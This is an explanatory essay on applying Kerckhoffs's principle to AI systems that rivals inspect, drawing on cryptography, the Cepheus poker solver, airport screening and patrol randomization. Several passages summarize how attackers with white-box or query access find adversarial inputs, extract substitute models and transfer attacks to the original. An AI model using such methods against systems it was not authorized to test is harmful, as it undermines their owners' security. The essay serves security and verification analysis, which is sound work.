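# Kerckhoffs's principle and whether AI systems legible to adversaries can stay secure

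## Kerckhoffs's principle and what it would mean for an AI system

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule of cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a small secret, such as a string of digits, that selects one of a very large number of ways to scramble a message. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published the rule in 1883, and cryptographers still design ciphers by it.

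The rule matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because rivals may want to inspect each other's systems. Two states that agree to limit military AI, for instance, would each have reason to check what the other's system does, but an inspector who learns how a system works may also learn how to attack it. Cryptographers have largely avoided this problem, because an enemy who knows the full design of a good cipher still can't read the messages without the key. An AI system could avoid it the same way only if some part of it worked like a key, and it isn't obvious which part that would be.

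A system is *legible* when an outsider, including an opponent, can read and check its design. *Security through obscurity* is the opposite policy of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

### Why the principle works for ciphers

Kerckhoffs wrote *La cryptographie militaire* for armies that sent their orders by telegraph. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives Kerckhoffs's six requirements for a cipher system in English. The cipher must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. The system "must not require secrecy", and the enemy must be able to steal it "without causing trouble". This requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it easily. For use in the field, the cipher must suit the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and using it must not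 demand mental strain or a long list of rules. Petitcolas concludes from the requirements about theft and keys that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle builds a cipher as though the enemy already had the design, but does not have to publish that design.

The mathematician Claude Shannon put the idea into mathematical form in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a family of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with its own probability. The sender chooses a key, which is an index i, and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and all the probabilities, but not the index. The secrecy comes entirely from the other keys the sender might have chosen. A system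 with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse the only transformation.

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, and he expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't. He answered that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run, since the enemy will find the system out. He added that ignorance of the system can count as part of the key. A codebreaker who can't tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can assign a probability to each. This way of counting suggests that obscurity tends to add little security. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another according to a fixed table, has 26! possible tables, about 4 × 10²⁶. Hiding which of three types with about that many keys each is in use roughly triples the possibilities, while adding one symbol to the alphabet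 multiplies them by 27.

Even a huge number of possible keys doesn't guarantee safety, because intercepted messages can reveal information about the key. Shannon estimated that an enemy who intercepts 15 letters of a substitution cipher will usually find many plausible decryptions, but with 50 letters will usually find only one. Perfect secrecy, where intercepting a message doesn't change the enemy's estimate of how likely each possible message is, requires the sender to generate key at least as fast as message text.

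The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the rule into computing in 1975. Their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists "open design" among eight principles for protecting data on shared machines. Under this principle, protection should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole design. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it. A sceptical user can also check that the system is good enough before relying on it, which is very close to what one state would want from inspecting another's AI. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed design secret.

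A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design, because the owner of a design has to invent a new one, test it and get it to every user. Publishing a design also lets outside critics examine it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how the US standards agency NIST picks ciphers through competitions in which every candidate must publish a full description. In one recent case, researchers who broke a scheme called SIDH found that their attack also worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

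DVD encryption shows how relying on a secret design can fail. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, explains that every disc had to contain the key for machines to play it, so the protection depended on users not knowing where to look. Programmers who wanted to watch DVDs on Linux computers reverse-engineered the system, possibly with the help of an accidental disclosure by the industry's own licensing body. That body then took to court the people who distributed the resulting program, in a case that ended in 2004. The cipher was also weak, partly because of US export controls when it was designed. Any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key in 18 seconds by trying possibilities. Secrecy had hidden a weakness that open review would very likely have caught, and the industry could hardly recall the players and discs it had already sold.

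### What a rival could see of an AI system

Most advanced AI systems today are built around neural networks, and a rival could learn about several parts of one. The *architecture* is how its computations are arranged, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. Together with the architecture, they determine what the network does with any input. The *world model* is whatever part of the system predicts how its surroundings behave or how good a situation is, as when a chess program estimates who is winning. Some designers build it as a separate component, but in other systems it is spread through the weights and nobody can locate it. The *objective* is what the developers train or instruct the system to pursue, such as a scoring formula or written instructions.

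All of these stay fixed for weeks or months at a time. The system's inputs, such as sensor readings, change from one occasion to the next, as do the random draws it uses to choose among possible actions.

Hall and colleagues observe that in ordinary security engineering, the design of a system is separate from the private data it handles. The two are harder to separate in AI because the training data shape the weights, so a developer who releases the weights risks exposing private data.

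Access also comes in degrees. An attacker with *white-box* access can read the whole system, while one with *black-box* access can only send inputs and see outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe levels in between, which depend on how many queries the attacker can make, whether they see the probabilities behind an answer or only the answer, and whether they have the training data. The paper is about *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Citing Kerckhoffs, Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but not vice versa.

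Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than it might seem. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives two reasons. First, an insider may leak the model, or someone may recover it from a device that runs it. Second, an attacker can send the model carefully chosen queries and train a substitute to imitate its answers. With full access to the substitute, the attacker can look for inputs that fool it and try them on the original. Many of them work, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. An owner who refuses inspection therefore keeps less secret than they might suppose, at least if a rival can interact with the system in some other way.

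### Which parts could serve as a key

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it meets two conditions. The defender must have an efficient way to generate a new secret after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about the current one. Fresh randomness drawn each time the model runs meets both conditions, even if the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

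Weights clearly fail the requirement that a key be easy to replace, because new weights mean a new training run, which takes a great deal of time and money for a large model. A new cipher key also has no relation to the old one, so whatever the enemy learned about the old key becomes useless. A retrained model, especially one trained on similar data by similar methods, will probably share many of its predecessor's errors, for the same reason that attacks carry over from Papernot's substitute models. Partial retraining would count as changing the key only if attacks prepared against the old weights stopped working on the new ones, and the shared errors make that doubtful. Weights also do poorly at resisting extraction, given how much an attacker can reproduce from queries alone.

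If an AI system uses no randomness and a rival holds its weights, the rival can work out in advance exactly what the system will do with any input the rival can supply. In Shannon's terms, this is a cipher with one possible key, where the enemy and the intended recipient have the same information.

The architecture and the objective also make poor secret keys. An owner who changes the architecture after a leak has to train the system again, and one who changes the objective ends up with a system that pursues something else.

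Random draws are the best candidate for an AI system's key. They are easy to replace, and past draws don't help anyone predict the next one. But they hide only which action the system will choose, so an attacker can still study all the possible actions. If those actions share a weakness, the attacker can exploit it without knowing which one comes next. There may also be few actions to choose from. Saltzer and Schroeder calculate that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, a reasonable obstacle to someone typing guesses at a terminal but a trivial one to a computer that tries a million per second. A system that picks at random among four sensible actions gives an attacker one chance in four of guessing right. That may be tolerable if the system faces the same choice thousands of times and can survive some correct guesses, but not if it must never fail.

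The system's current inputs, such as a player's cards, could also work as a key when the rival can't observe them. They go out of date on their own, so the owner doesn't have to replace them, but the system's actions may reveal them, much as intercepted letters can reveal a cipher key. Finally, ordinary cryptographic keys can encrypt stored weights or authenticate commands. These are keys in exactly Kerckhoffs's sense, but they keep outsiders away from the model and don't protect against a rival whom the owner has given access.

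To replace a leaked secret, the owner also has to know that it leaked. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a commander who knows that the enemy has a tactical plan can have the staff write another. They doubted that computers could reliably record such losses, since copying usually does no physical damage and a clever intruder can erase the traces. An agreed inspection has an advantage over theft here because the owner knows what the rival saw and when.

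### The argument over obscurity

Pavlovic, a computer scientist, thinks the field has accepted Kerckhoffs's principle too readily. Shannon assumed an enemy with unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman later assumed one with limited computing power, and modern cryptography grew out of that change. Yet cryptographers still assume that the attacker will find any attack that exists, which makes the attacker what Pavlovic calls "an omnipotent programmer". He argues that real attackers have limited ingenuity and that a defender should be able to take advantage of that.

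Pavlovic uses a distinction from game theory. In a game of *imperfect* information, players don't know each other's cards but know what kind of player they face. In a game of *incomplete* information, they know neither. Kerckhoffs and Shannon treat security as a game of imperfect information, in which the keys correspond to the hidden cards and the system to the known kind of player. Pavlovic believes real security is a game of incomplete information, so a defender can improve the odds by studying the attacker and concealing the defender's own methods.

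His best illustration uses the conjecture that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A proof carries a million-dollar prize. In the illustration, a system protects a bank account of $900,000 and is designed so that any successful attack would also yield a proof of P ≠ NP. The attack may well exist, and it may run quickly. But whoever found it would have something worth more than the money in the account, and the best mathematicians had looked for such a proof for decades without success. The later version of *Gaming security by obscurity* turns this into a measure called logical distance, which is the number of steps needed by the fastest of the shortest programs that convert a description of the system S into an attack A. A system is "logically secure" if this number is large for every possible attack.

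This proposal isn't really a defence of hiding things, because the attacker in the example can read the entire system, as Kerckhoffs would want. The protection comes from the difficulty of working out an attack from it. Pavlovic concedes that programs are harder to hide than data, because a disguised program still has to run, while encrypted data only have to stay unreadable. Cryptographers have proved that running some programs inevitably reveals their code. He also leaves developing the technical details of logical complexity to future work.

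An attacker can exploit a neural network's weights without understanding them. General-purpose search methods can use the weights directly to find inputs that cause errors, so finding an attack is often easy once the weights are known. The lack of understanding may be a bigger problem for an inspector, who wants to know what the system will do in general and not just find one input that breaks it.

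The more modest view that obscurity is worth having as one layer among several has much wider support. Saltzer and Schroeder mention ignorance, alongside contracts and barbed wire, as something that may supply part of the protection a system needs. An encyclopedia article on *Kerckhoffs' Principle* describes how British codebreakers attacking Enigma, the German cipher machine, were delayed because they didn't know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors, which no key setting changed. The article still warns against relying on this kind of secrecy. Governments also often keep the ciphers for their classified traffic secret, even when those ciphers might be strong enough to publish.

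Hall and colleagues call the idea that hiding a design can help "in a technical sense *correct*", since attackers must first work out the design if an owner installs the best available protections and then says nothing about them. But they object to depending on obscurity, because it gives owners a false sense of security and keeps away the outsiders who would have found the flaws. They see AI developers repeating the software industry's early mistakes, for example with terms of service that prohibit the work needed to find vulnerabilities. They favour the practice that security researchers settled on over several decades, in which the finder of a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that allows for a fix.

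Hall and colleagues also identify places where the comparison fails. The most awkward is that developers train AI systems to score well on a measure that stands in for what they actually want, and people who know the measure can game it. Publishing a system's full workings can therefore make it less useful for its purpose, a problem for which Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research. They still see important benefits in disclosure, because an analyst who can't see the measure will understand the system very incompletely. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, since known vulnerabilities can be hard to fix in both biology and AI.

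Until recently, the case against obscurity rested mostly on experience. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) adds a mathematical argument. In its model, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find, while others exploit or sell them and tend to gain more from doing so. Examining a closed system has a cost, while examining an open one is free. If several hackers search the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability w(sᵢ) / Σⱼ w(sⱼ), where sᵢ is hacker i's skill and w increases with skill.

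The result arises because only hackers who expect a large reward will find a closed system worth the effort of examining, and these hackers are disproportionately malicious. Let β be the share of malicious hackers in the whole population. Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, when no hacker would gain by switching targets alone, malicious hackers win more than β of the value hackers take from closed systems and less than β of the value hackers take from open ones. With enough hackers, a closed system is also more likely in absolute terms than an open one to fall to a malicious hacker first. The number need not be large, since the chance that nobody examines a system is below 1 percent when an average of five hackers do.

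An inspection by a rival state meets few of these conditions. The rival is a single examiner with no wish to report flaws, so the inspection lacks the well-meaning hackers who produce the benefit of openness. Publishing the system would bring them in, but would also expose it to every other attacker. Even then, the proof requires that at least a few well-meaning hackers can examine an open system at no cost, which may not hold for a model that needs expensive hardware to run. Park and Park do not model what happens after a flaw is found, but they note that AI tools already find software flaws faster than developers can patch them, and that the backlog is growing. A flaw in a neural network's weights may be even harder to repair, since there is often no single faulty line to correct and the owner may have to retrain the model.

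## A poker strategy published in full

Poker is an unusually clear example of a system that stays secure after its owners disclose how it works. Cepheus is a program for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and a capped number of raises. Each player receives two private cards, and the players bet as five shared cards appear in stages. Researchers at the University of Alberta announced the program in *Science* in January 2015 and opened a website where visitors could play against it and inspect its strategy. For every situation, the strategy gives the probability of folding, calling and raising. The university also describes the program's code as open source, so a rival with enough computers could rebuild the strategy.

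An opponent who made perfect use of the published strategy would still win almost nothing. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of the *Science* article, that no opponent can win more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. If the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, were $10, that would be about a cent a hand.

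### Why an informed opponent gains nothing

Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock 40 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 30 percent, and the loser of each round pays the winner 1. The opponent knows these percentages but not the next choice. On average, the opponent's options earn the following:

| Opponent plays | Against 40/30/30 | Against one third each |
|---|---|---|
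| Rock | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | 0 |

The informed opponent plays paper every time and wins an average of 0.1 per round. An opponent who didn't know the percentages would need a couple of hundred rounds to be reasonably sure that rock was coming up too often, so secrecy gives the biased player that much delay. Playing each option a third of the time removes the weakness, because every reply then earns zero on average, even if the opponent knows the percentages.

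Both players use a *mixed strategy*, a rule that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much less it gets on average against the opponent best suited to beat it than an optimal strategy would get. Exploitability is 0.1 for the biased player and zero for the uniform one.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that an unexploitable strategy exists in every finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, which game theorists call a *zero-sum* game. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, x the first player's probabilities and y the opponent's. The minimax theorem is that

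max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v

On the left, the first player announces x and the opponent picks the best reply to it. On the right, the opponent has to announce first. Both sides of the equation equal v, the value of the game, so a player with an optimal strategy loses nothing by announcing it. This depends on randomisation, because if the players had to announce a definite move, whoever announced first at rock-paper-scissors would lose every round.

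Playing uniformly at random in rock-paper-scissors is safe, but it also wins nothing on average from an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, many mistakes lose money even to a strategy that makes no attempt to exploit them. Over two years, visitors using 39,564 usernames played about 3.6 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Most of them quit early, so Bowling and colleagues also looked at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranking these players on half of their hands and measuring them on the other half. The best fifth still lost 87 thousandths per hand, while a professional typically hopes to win 50 from a weaker opponent.

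### Learning by self-play

Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, far too many for anyone to solve with a table like the one above. The Alberta team used a version of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, in which two copies of an algorithm play each other repeatedly. Each copy keeps a record, for every action at every decision point, of how much more it would have won so far by always choosing that action there. This amount is the action's *regret*. On the next pass the algorithm chooses each action with probability

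p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ_b R⁺(b)

where R⁺(a) is the regret of action a, or zero if the regret is negative. If the regrets are 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −3 for folding, the algorithm raises three times in four, calls once in four and never folds. The method is "counterfactual" because it weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions are to lead to that point, assuming that the player does everything possible to reach it.

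The average regret per pass shrinks towards zero, so after many passes neither copy could have done much better against the other by sticking to any single strategy. Their average strategies are then almost the best possible replies to each other, which in a two-player zero-sum game makes both strategies almost unexploitable.

Cepheus used a faster variant called CFR+, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits to a hobbyist, Oskari Tammelin. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has long looked bad can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), it converged more than ten times faster than the earlier method. Even so, the computation for Cepheus took 200 machines 68.5 days, made 1,579 passes through the whole game and filled about 11 terabytes of disk.

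### Measuring the worst case

Finding the reply that earns the most against a fixed strategy is a one-player problem. If σ is the strategy, b(σ) the best reply to it and u the strategy's average winnings, then the exploitability is v − u(σ, b(σ)). To find b(σ), the opponent works backwards from the end of the hand. At each point, the opponent uses the strategy's known probabilities to work out how likely the strategy's player is to have got there with each possible pair of cards, then picks the action that earns the most on average against that mix.

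The obvious way to calculate a best response visits every state of the game, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the work to 76 processor-days, partly by handling together all the states that look the same to a spectator who can't see the private cards. The answer is exact apart from rounding. It covers every opponent who keeps to the rules, so no such opponent can later find a better attack. Security tests of most AI systems can't give this guarantee, because they cover only the attacks someone has tried.

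Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that achieves at least the game's value from the starting position. "Essentially" means that the remaining error is too small to show up in a lifetime of play, which they define as 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime is uncertain by about 1.64 × 5/√61,000,000, or one thousandth of a big blind, at the 95 percent level. Cepheus loses slightly less than this per hand on average to an opponent who always makes the best possible reply, so that opponent would have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime of play behind. A computer that could play billions of hands against Cepheus for money would eventually make a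 measurable profit.

### The cards and the random draws as a key

The published strategy leaves two things hidden, the private cards and the random draws that choose between actions. The cards serve as a key with 1,326 possible values, one for each pair, and every deal replaces it. When Cepheus raises, it leaks information about its cards, because an opponent who knows how often it raises with each hand can update the probability of every hand it might hold. The strategy limits this leak by playing weak and strong hands the same way often enough that a raise doesn't reveal the hand. The exploitability figure already allows for an opponent who draws every such inference correctly.

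The draws need a reliable source of randomness, and long series of games need a lot of it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only optimal strategy is to toss a fresh coin every round. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich, 2011) shows that playing optimally for n rounds takes n random bits, and that players with fewer bits can stay near an equilibrium only to the extent that the shortage is small. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the result to all two-player zero-sum games that require randomisation. The number of random bits has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and an opponent with unlimited computing power can profit from any serious shortage.

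Cryptography offers a way around this if the opponent's computing power is limited. Most cryptographers believe that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, a player can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can tell from real coin tosses. Hubáček and colleagues also proved that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can reconstruct enough of the hidden randomness to predict a player who is short of it, and win more than the game's value. The seed is therefore a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and a player who lets it leak becomes predictable, however good the published strategy is. The same applies to a security agency that uses random draws to schedule its patrols.

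### Programs that secrecy had protected

Earlier poker programs looked almost as good as Cepheus as long as nobody studied them closely. Hyperborean 2009, an Alberta competition entry, lost only 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, but a best reply computed against it would have won 441. Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern among seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Four of them lost fewer than 10 thousandths per hand to the top-ranked program, but the worst-case losses of the seven ranged from 135 to 422. A program that folded every hand would have lost 750. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent who didn't know the whole strategy in advance was unlikely to inflict the worst-case loss, so obscurity was protecting these programs.

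The gap was far larger in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of chips and the game can have over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Nobody could compute an exact best reply, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attacker. It has access to the program's strategy and tracks the probability of each hand, but it looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets after that. Because this attacker plays a legal strategy, the best opponent could win at least as much as it does.

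Even this crude attacker won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. The programs would have lost only a quarter as much by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs in that year's competition had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind of one another. Most of the weakness came from how the developers had simplified the game, by grouping similar hands and playing them all alike. Rival programs had no information about the groupings and couldn't exploit them. Publishing the strategies would have made them easy to beat, which the competition results did not show.

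### Where the guarantee stops

Cepheus's security depends on conditions that few other systems meet, including that its developers knew the rules exactly. Lisý and Bowling also tested a no-limit program that distinguished every hand but had learned with only four options: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Against opponents limited to the same options, its exploitability was only 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When their attacker could choose among 56 betting options, it won between 1,607 and 2,403 thousandths per hand, depending on the rounds in which it used them and on how the program interpreted bets it hadn't learned. A system that acts in the physical world also always has a simplified model of what its opponents can do, so publishing that model could show a rival which moves it leaves out.

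The minimax theorem also guarantees only the average result over many hands. Cepheus can lose any particular hand, which is fine in poker but not in a setting where one loss is a catastrophe. The theorem applies only when the two players' interests are strictly opposed. Two states that both want to avoid a war share an interest, and a minimax strategy may leave them much worse off than cooperating would.

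The argument fails with three or more players, even if the total winnings are fixed. At an equilibrium, no single player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game this also protects each player against whatever the other does, because the other can only hurt them by gaining. With three players, one opponent can hurt a player without gaining, because the gain can go to the third player. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example with players i, j and k. Player i switches to an action that wins 1 from j and loses 1 to k, so i's own total doesn't change. But j can now avoid the loss by switching too, which leaves i down 1 and k up 1. Two cooperating opponents can do this deliberately. Pluribus, a program that plays strong six-player poker, has no safety guarantee, and nobody has solved a multiplayer game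 the way Cepheus solved limit hold'em.

Li and Huang have a partial remedy for programs that refine a precomputed strategy during play, as Pluribus does. They measure the most any one player could gain by changing strategy, and they prove an upper limit on how far a given refinement can raise that amount. In tests on two miniature three-player poker games, unchecked refinements raised it noticeably in 80 percent of cases in one game and 12 percent in the other. A program that rejected any refinement whose limit was too high made no harmful changes. In a six-player game, the check took 27 seconds and the refinement itself took 170 minutes. The check doesn't cover opponents who change their strategies together, and it limits the harm from a refinement without showing that the original strategy was safe.

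Two-player games are getting easier to check. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of decision points, such as a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Using these programs to compare learning methods over 7,000 training runs, they found that algorithms designed specially for such games did no better than simple general-purpose ones. These games are still tens of millions of times smaller than limit hold'em. In larger games, researchers mostly have to train an attacker and see how much it wins. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used this method to exploit a version of the board-game program AlphaZero. The method can prove that a weakness exists,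 but a failed attack proves very little.

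## Airport screening with secret profiles, published odds and random checks

Publishing the poker program Cepheus was safe because its strategy had almost no weakness for an opponent to find. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on secrecy instead when it introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPPS) in 1999. The software compared each passenger's ticket-buying history with a profile drawn from data on past terrorists. It flagged the closest matches on each flight, 3 to 8 percent of passengers, for a more thorough search. The government kept the profile secret because it thought criminals who knew it could easily defeat the system.

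Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that a terrorist group could get round the profile without learning what was in it. The group sends an unarmed member on an ordinary flight to see whether security staff single them out, which the member will notice when staff search their bags. If staff do single them out, the group tries someone else. Once it finds a member whom the system repeatedly ignores, it sends that member with a bomb. The test flights carry little risk because an unarmed passenger has done nothing that would justify an arrest.

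### What the secret profile was worth

Chakrabarti and Strauss modelled an airport with enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75 percent of the time and ordinary screening catches one 25 percent of the time. If the airport picks the 8 percent at random, it catches 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29 percent of attackers. If it picks 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, it catches

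0.02 × 0.75 + c × 0.75 + (0.98 − c) × 0.25 = 0.26 + 0.5c

where c is the probability that the profile flags the attacker. A profile that flagged half of all attackers would catch 51 percent of them, far more than random selection. But for someone the profile never flags, c is zero and the chance of capture falls to 26 percent. The profile does worse than random selection whenever c is below 6 percent.

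A group can't make infinitely many test flights, so Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several guesses about how passengers' scores were distributed. After four flights without a flag, the chosen member had a better chance of getting through than under random selection, and after six, the profile was useless. This was true even when the profile was good at telling terrorists from other passengers.

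The detection rates were arbitrary, and the real scores were secret. The direction of the result doesn't depend much on either, since a person whom the profile always ignores faces only the 2 percent random search. It does depend on the group having enough varied members whose scores stay much the same between flights. Chakrabarti and Strauss went too far in concluding that any profile is less secure than random selection, because a lone attacker can't swap places with someone the profile misses. Even in a group, the profile would flag roughly five recruits in six on the first trip, under their most favourable assumptions about it.

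The profile was a poor key by cryptographic standards. It probably stayed the same for long periods, and every flight gave the group another yes-or-no answer about one of its members. Random searches gave the group no such information, and better screening for everyone required no secret. In the model, raising the detection rate of ordinary screening from 25 to 40 percent increased the overall detection rate under random selection from 29 to about 43 percent.

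### Patrols that assume attackers are watching

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to alternate their road checkpoints from day to day, and anyone who watched for a few days could work out the pattern. In August 2007 they began using a program, ARMOR, to randomise the checkpoints, and a few months later they also used it to assign dog patrols to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues, who designed the program, assumed that attackers observe the police over time and learn the odds (*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, 2008).

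ARMOR treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. The police estimate what a successful or failed attack on each target would be worth to them and to several types of attacker. ARMOR then computes the odds that give the police the best average result when every type of attacker responds as well as it can. It uses those odds to draw each schedule at random.

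Suppose one guard can protect either site A, where an attack would do 3 units of damage, or site B, where it would do 1. An attack on the guarded site always fails. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. The table gives the average damage per attack.

| Guard's policy | Attacker knows the odds | Attacker also knows today's post |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 1 | 1 |
| At A half the time | 1.5 | 2 |
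| At A three quarters of the time | 0.75 | 1.5 |

With the guard at A three quarters of the time, attacking A does 3 × ¼ = 0.75 damage on average, and attacking B does 1 × ¾ = 0.75. An attacker who knows nothing and tosses a coin also does 0.75 on average, so learning the odds doesn't help. An observer can infer from the odds that the defender values A three times as much as B, but can't use this to do more damage.

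Knowing the day's posting, though, helps the attacker a great deal. The attacker then does 1 unit of damage on the three days in four when the guard is at A and 3 units on the fourth, an average of 1.5. Against such an attacker, the defender would do better to keep the guard at A permanently.

Weighted odds scored much better than equal odds on the payoffs that the police estimated and ARMOR optimises. On one Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams assigned with equal odds scored −1.47. This comparison shows the value of the weighting only if the police estimated the payoffs well. Officers made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport, but Pita and colleagues point out that this wasn't a controlled experiment. Officers can override a schedule, and the program warns them when they force an unlikely choice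 or forbid a likely one. Frequent overrides would replace the calculated odds with human habits, which attackers can learn.

### When announcing the odds helps

In the two-site example, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so by the minimax theorem the defender neither gains nor loses by announcing the odds. Announcing them can help the defender when there are outcomes both sides want to avoid.

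Suppose the police spend 2 on each patrol and lose 10 from a successful attack. The attacker gains 10 from a success and loses 10 if caught, and a patrol always catches the attacker. If the police patrol with probability q, the attacker expects 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, which is negative once q is above one half. Police who commit to patrolling on 51 percent of days deter the attack and spend about 1 a day. Without a commitment, the police would be tempted to stop patrolling as soon as attacks stopped, and the attacker would know it. In equilibrium, the attacker would then attack on a fifth of days, and the police would lose an average of 2 a day, including the cost of patrols. The commitment works only if the attacker believes it, so the police benefit when the attacker can see how often they patrol.

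Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain that a leader who commits to the best odds never does worse than in an equilibrium where both sides choose at the same time. This assumes that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers, but the leader can usually arrange this by adjusting the odds slightly.

The police may not know whether an attacker has been watching. In games like the Los Angeles one, where each team covers a single target, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the best odds to announce are also optimal against an attacker who hasn't seen them. This result can fail if teams have to cover fixed groups of targets, as air marshals do when they fly out and back, though it very rarely failed in their experiments. It failed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

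Keeping the locations of checks secret is useful only when the chance of being caught is high enough to deter people. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004) compares secret and announced police locations as ways to deter speeding. If there are few police and their locations are secret, the risk of a fine is too small to slow anyone down, so it's better to reveal the locations and at least stop speeding on those roads. If police are plentiful or fines are high, secrecy makes drivers slow down everywhere.

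### Rules that people can game

Publishing a scoring rule is riskier than publishing patrol odds, because the people it scores can change the information it uses. Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. In the model that Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the owner publishes a rule, and each person alters their data if a favourable decision is worth the effort or expense. The owner tries to choose a rule that still makes accurate decisions after people have made these changes.

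A hypothetical bank wants to lend only to people whose credit score is at least 600. To get a loan, any applicant would pay to raise their score by up to 40 points, though the extra points don't make them more likely to repay. If the bank publishes a threshold of 600, everyone who started at 560 or above gets a loan. If it publishes 640, only those who started at 600 or above get one, because the others would need more than 40 points. The bank loses no accuracy by publishing the higher threshold, but applicants who started between 600 and 639 have to pay for a pointless improvement in their scores.

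If the bank keeps the 640 threshold secret and applicants guess 630, those scoring 600 to 629 raise their scores to 630, those scoring 630 to 639 do nothing, and the bank rejects them all. A 10-point error therefore denies loans to good customers across a 40-point band. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues identified this mechanism in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) and defined the *price of opacity* as the classifier's error rate when people must guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

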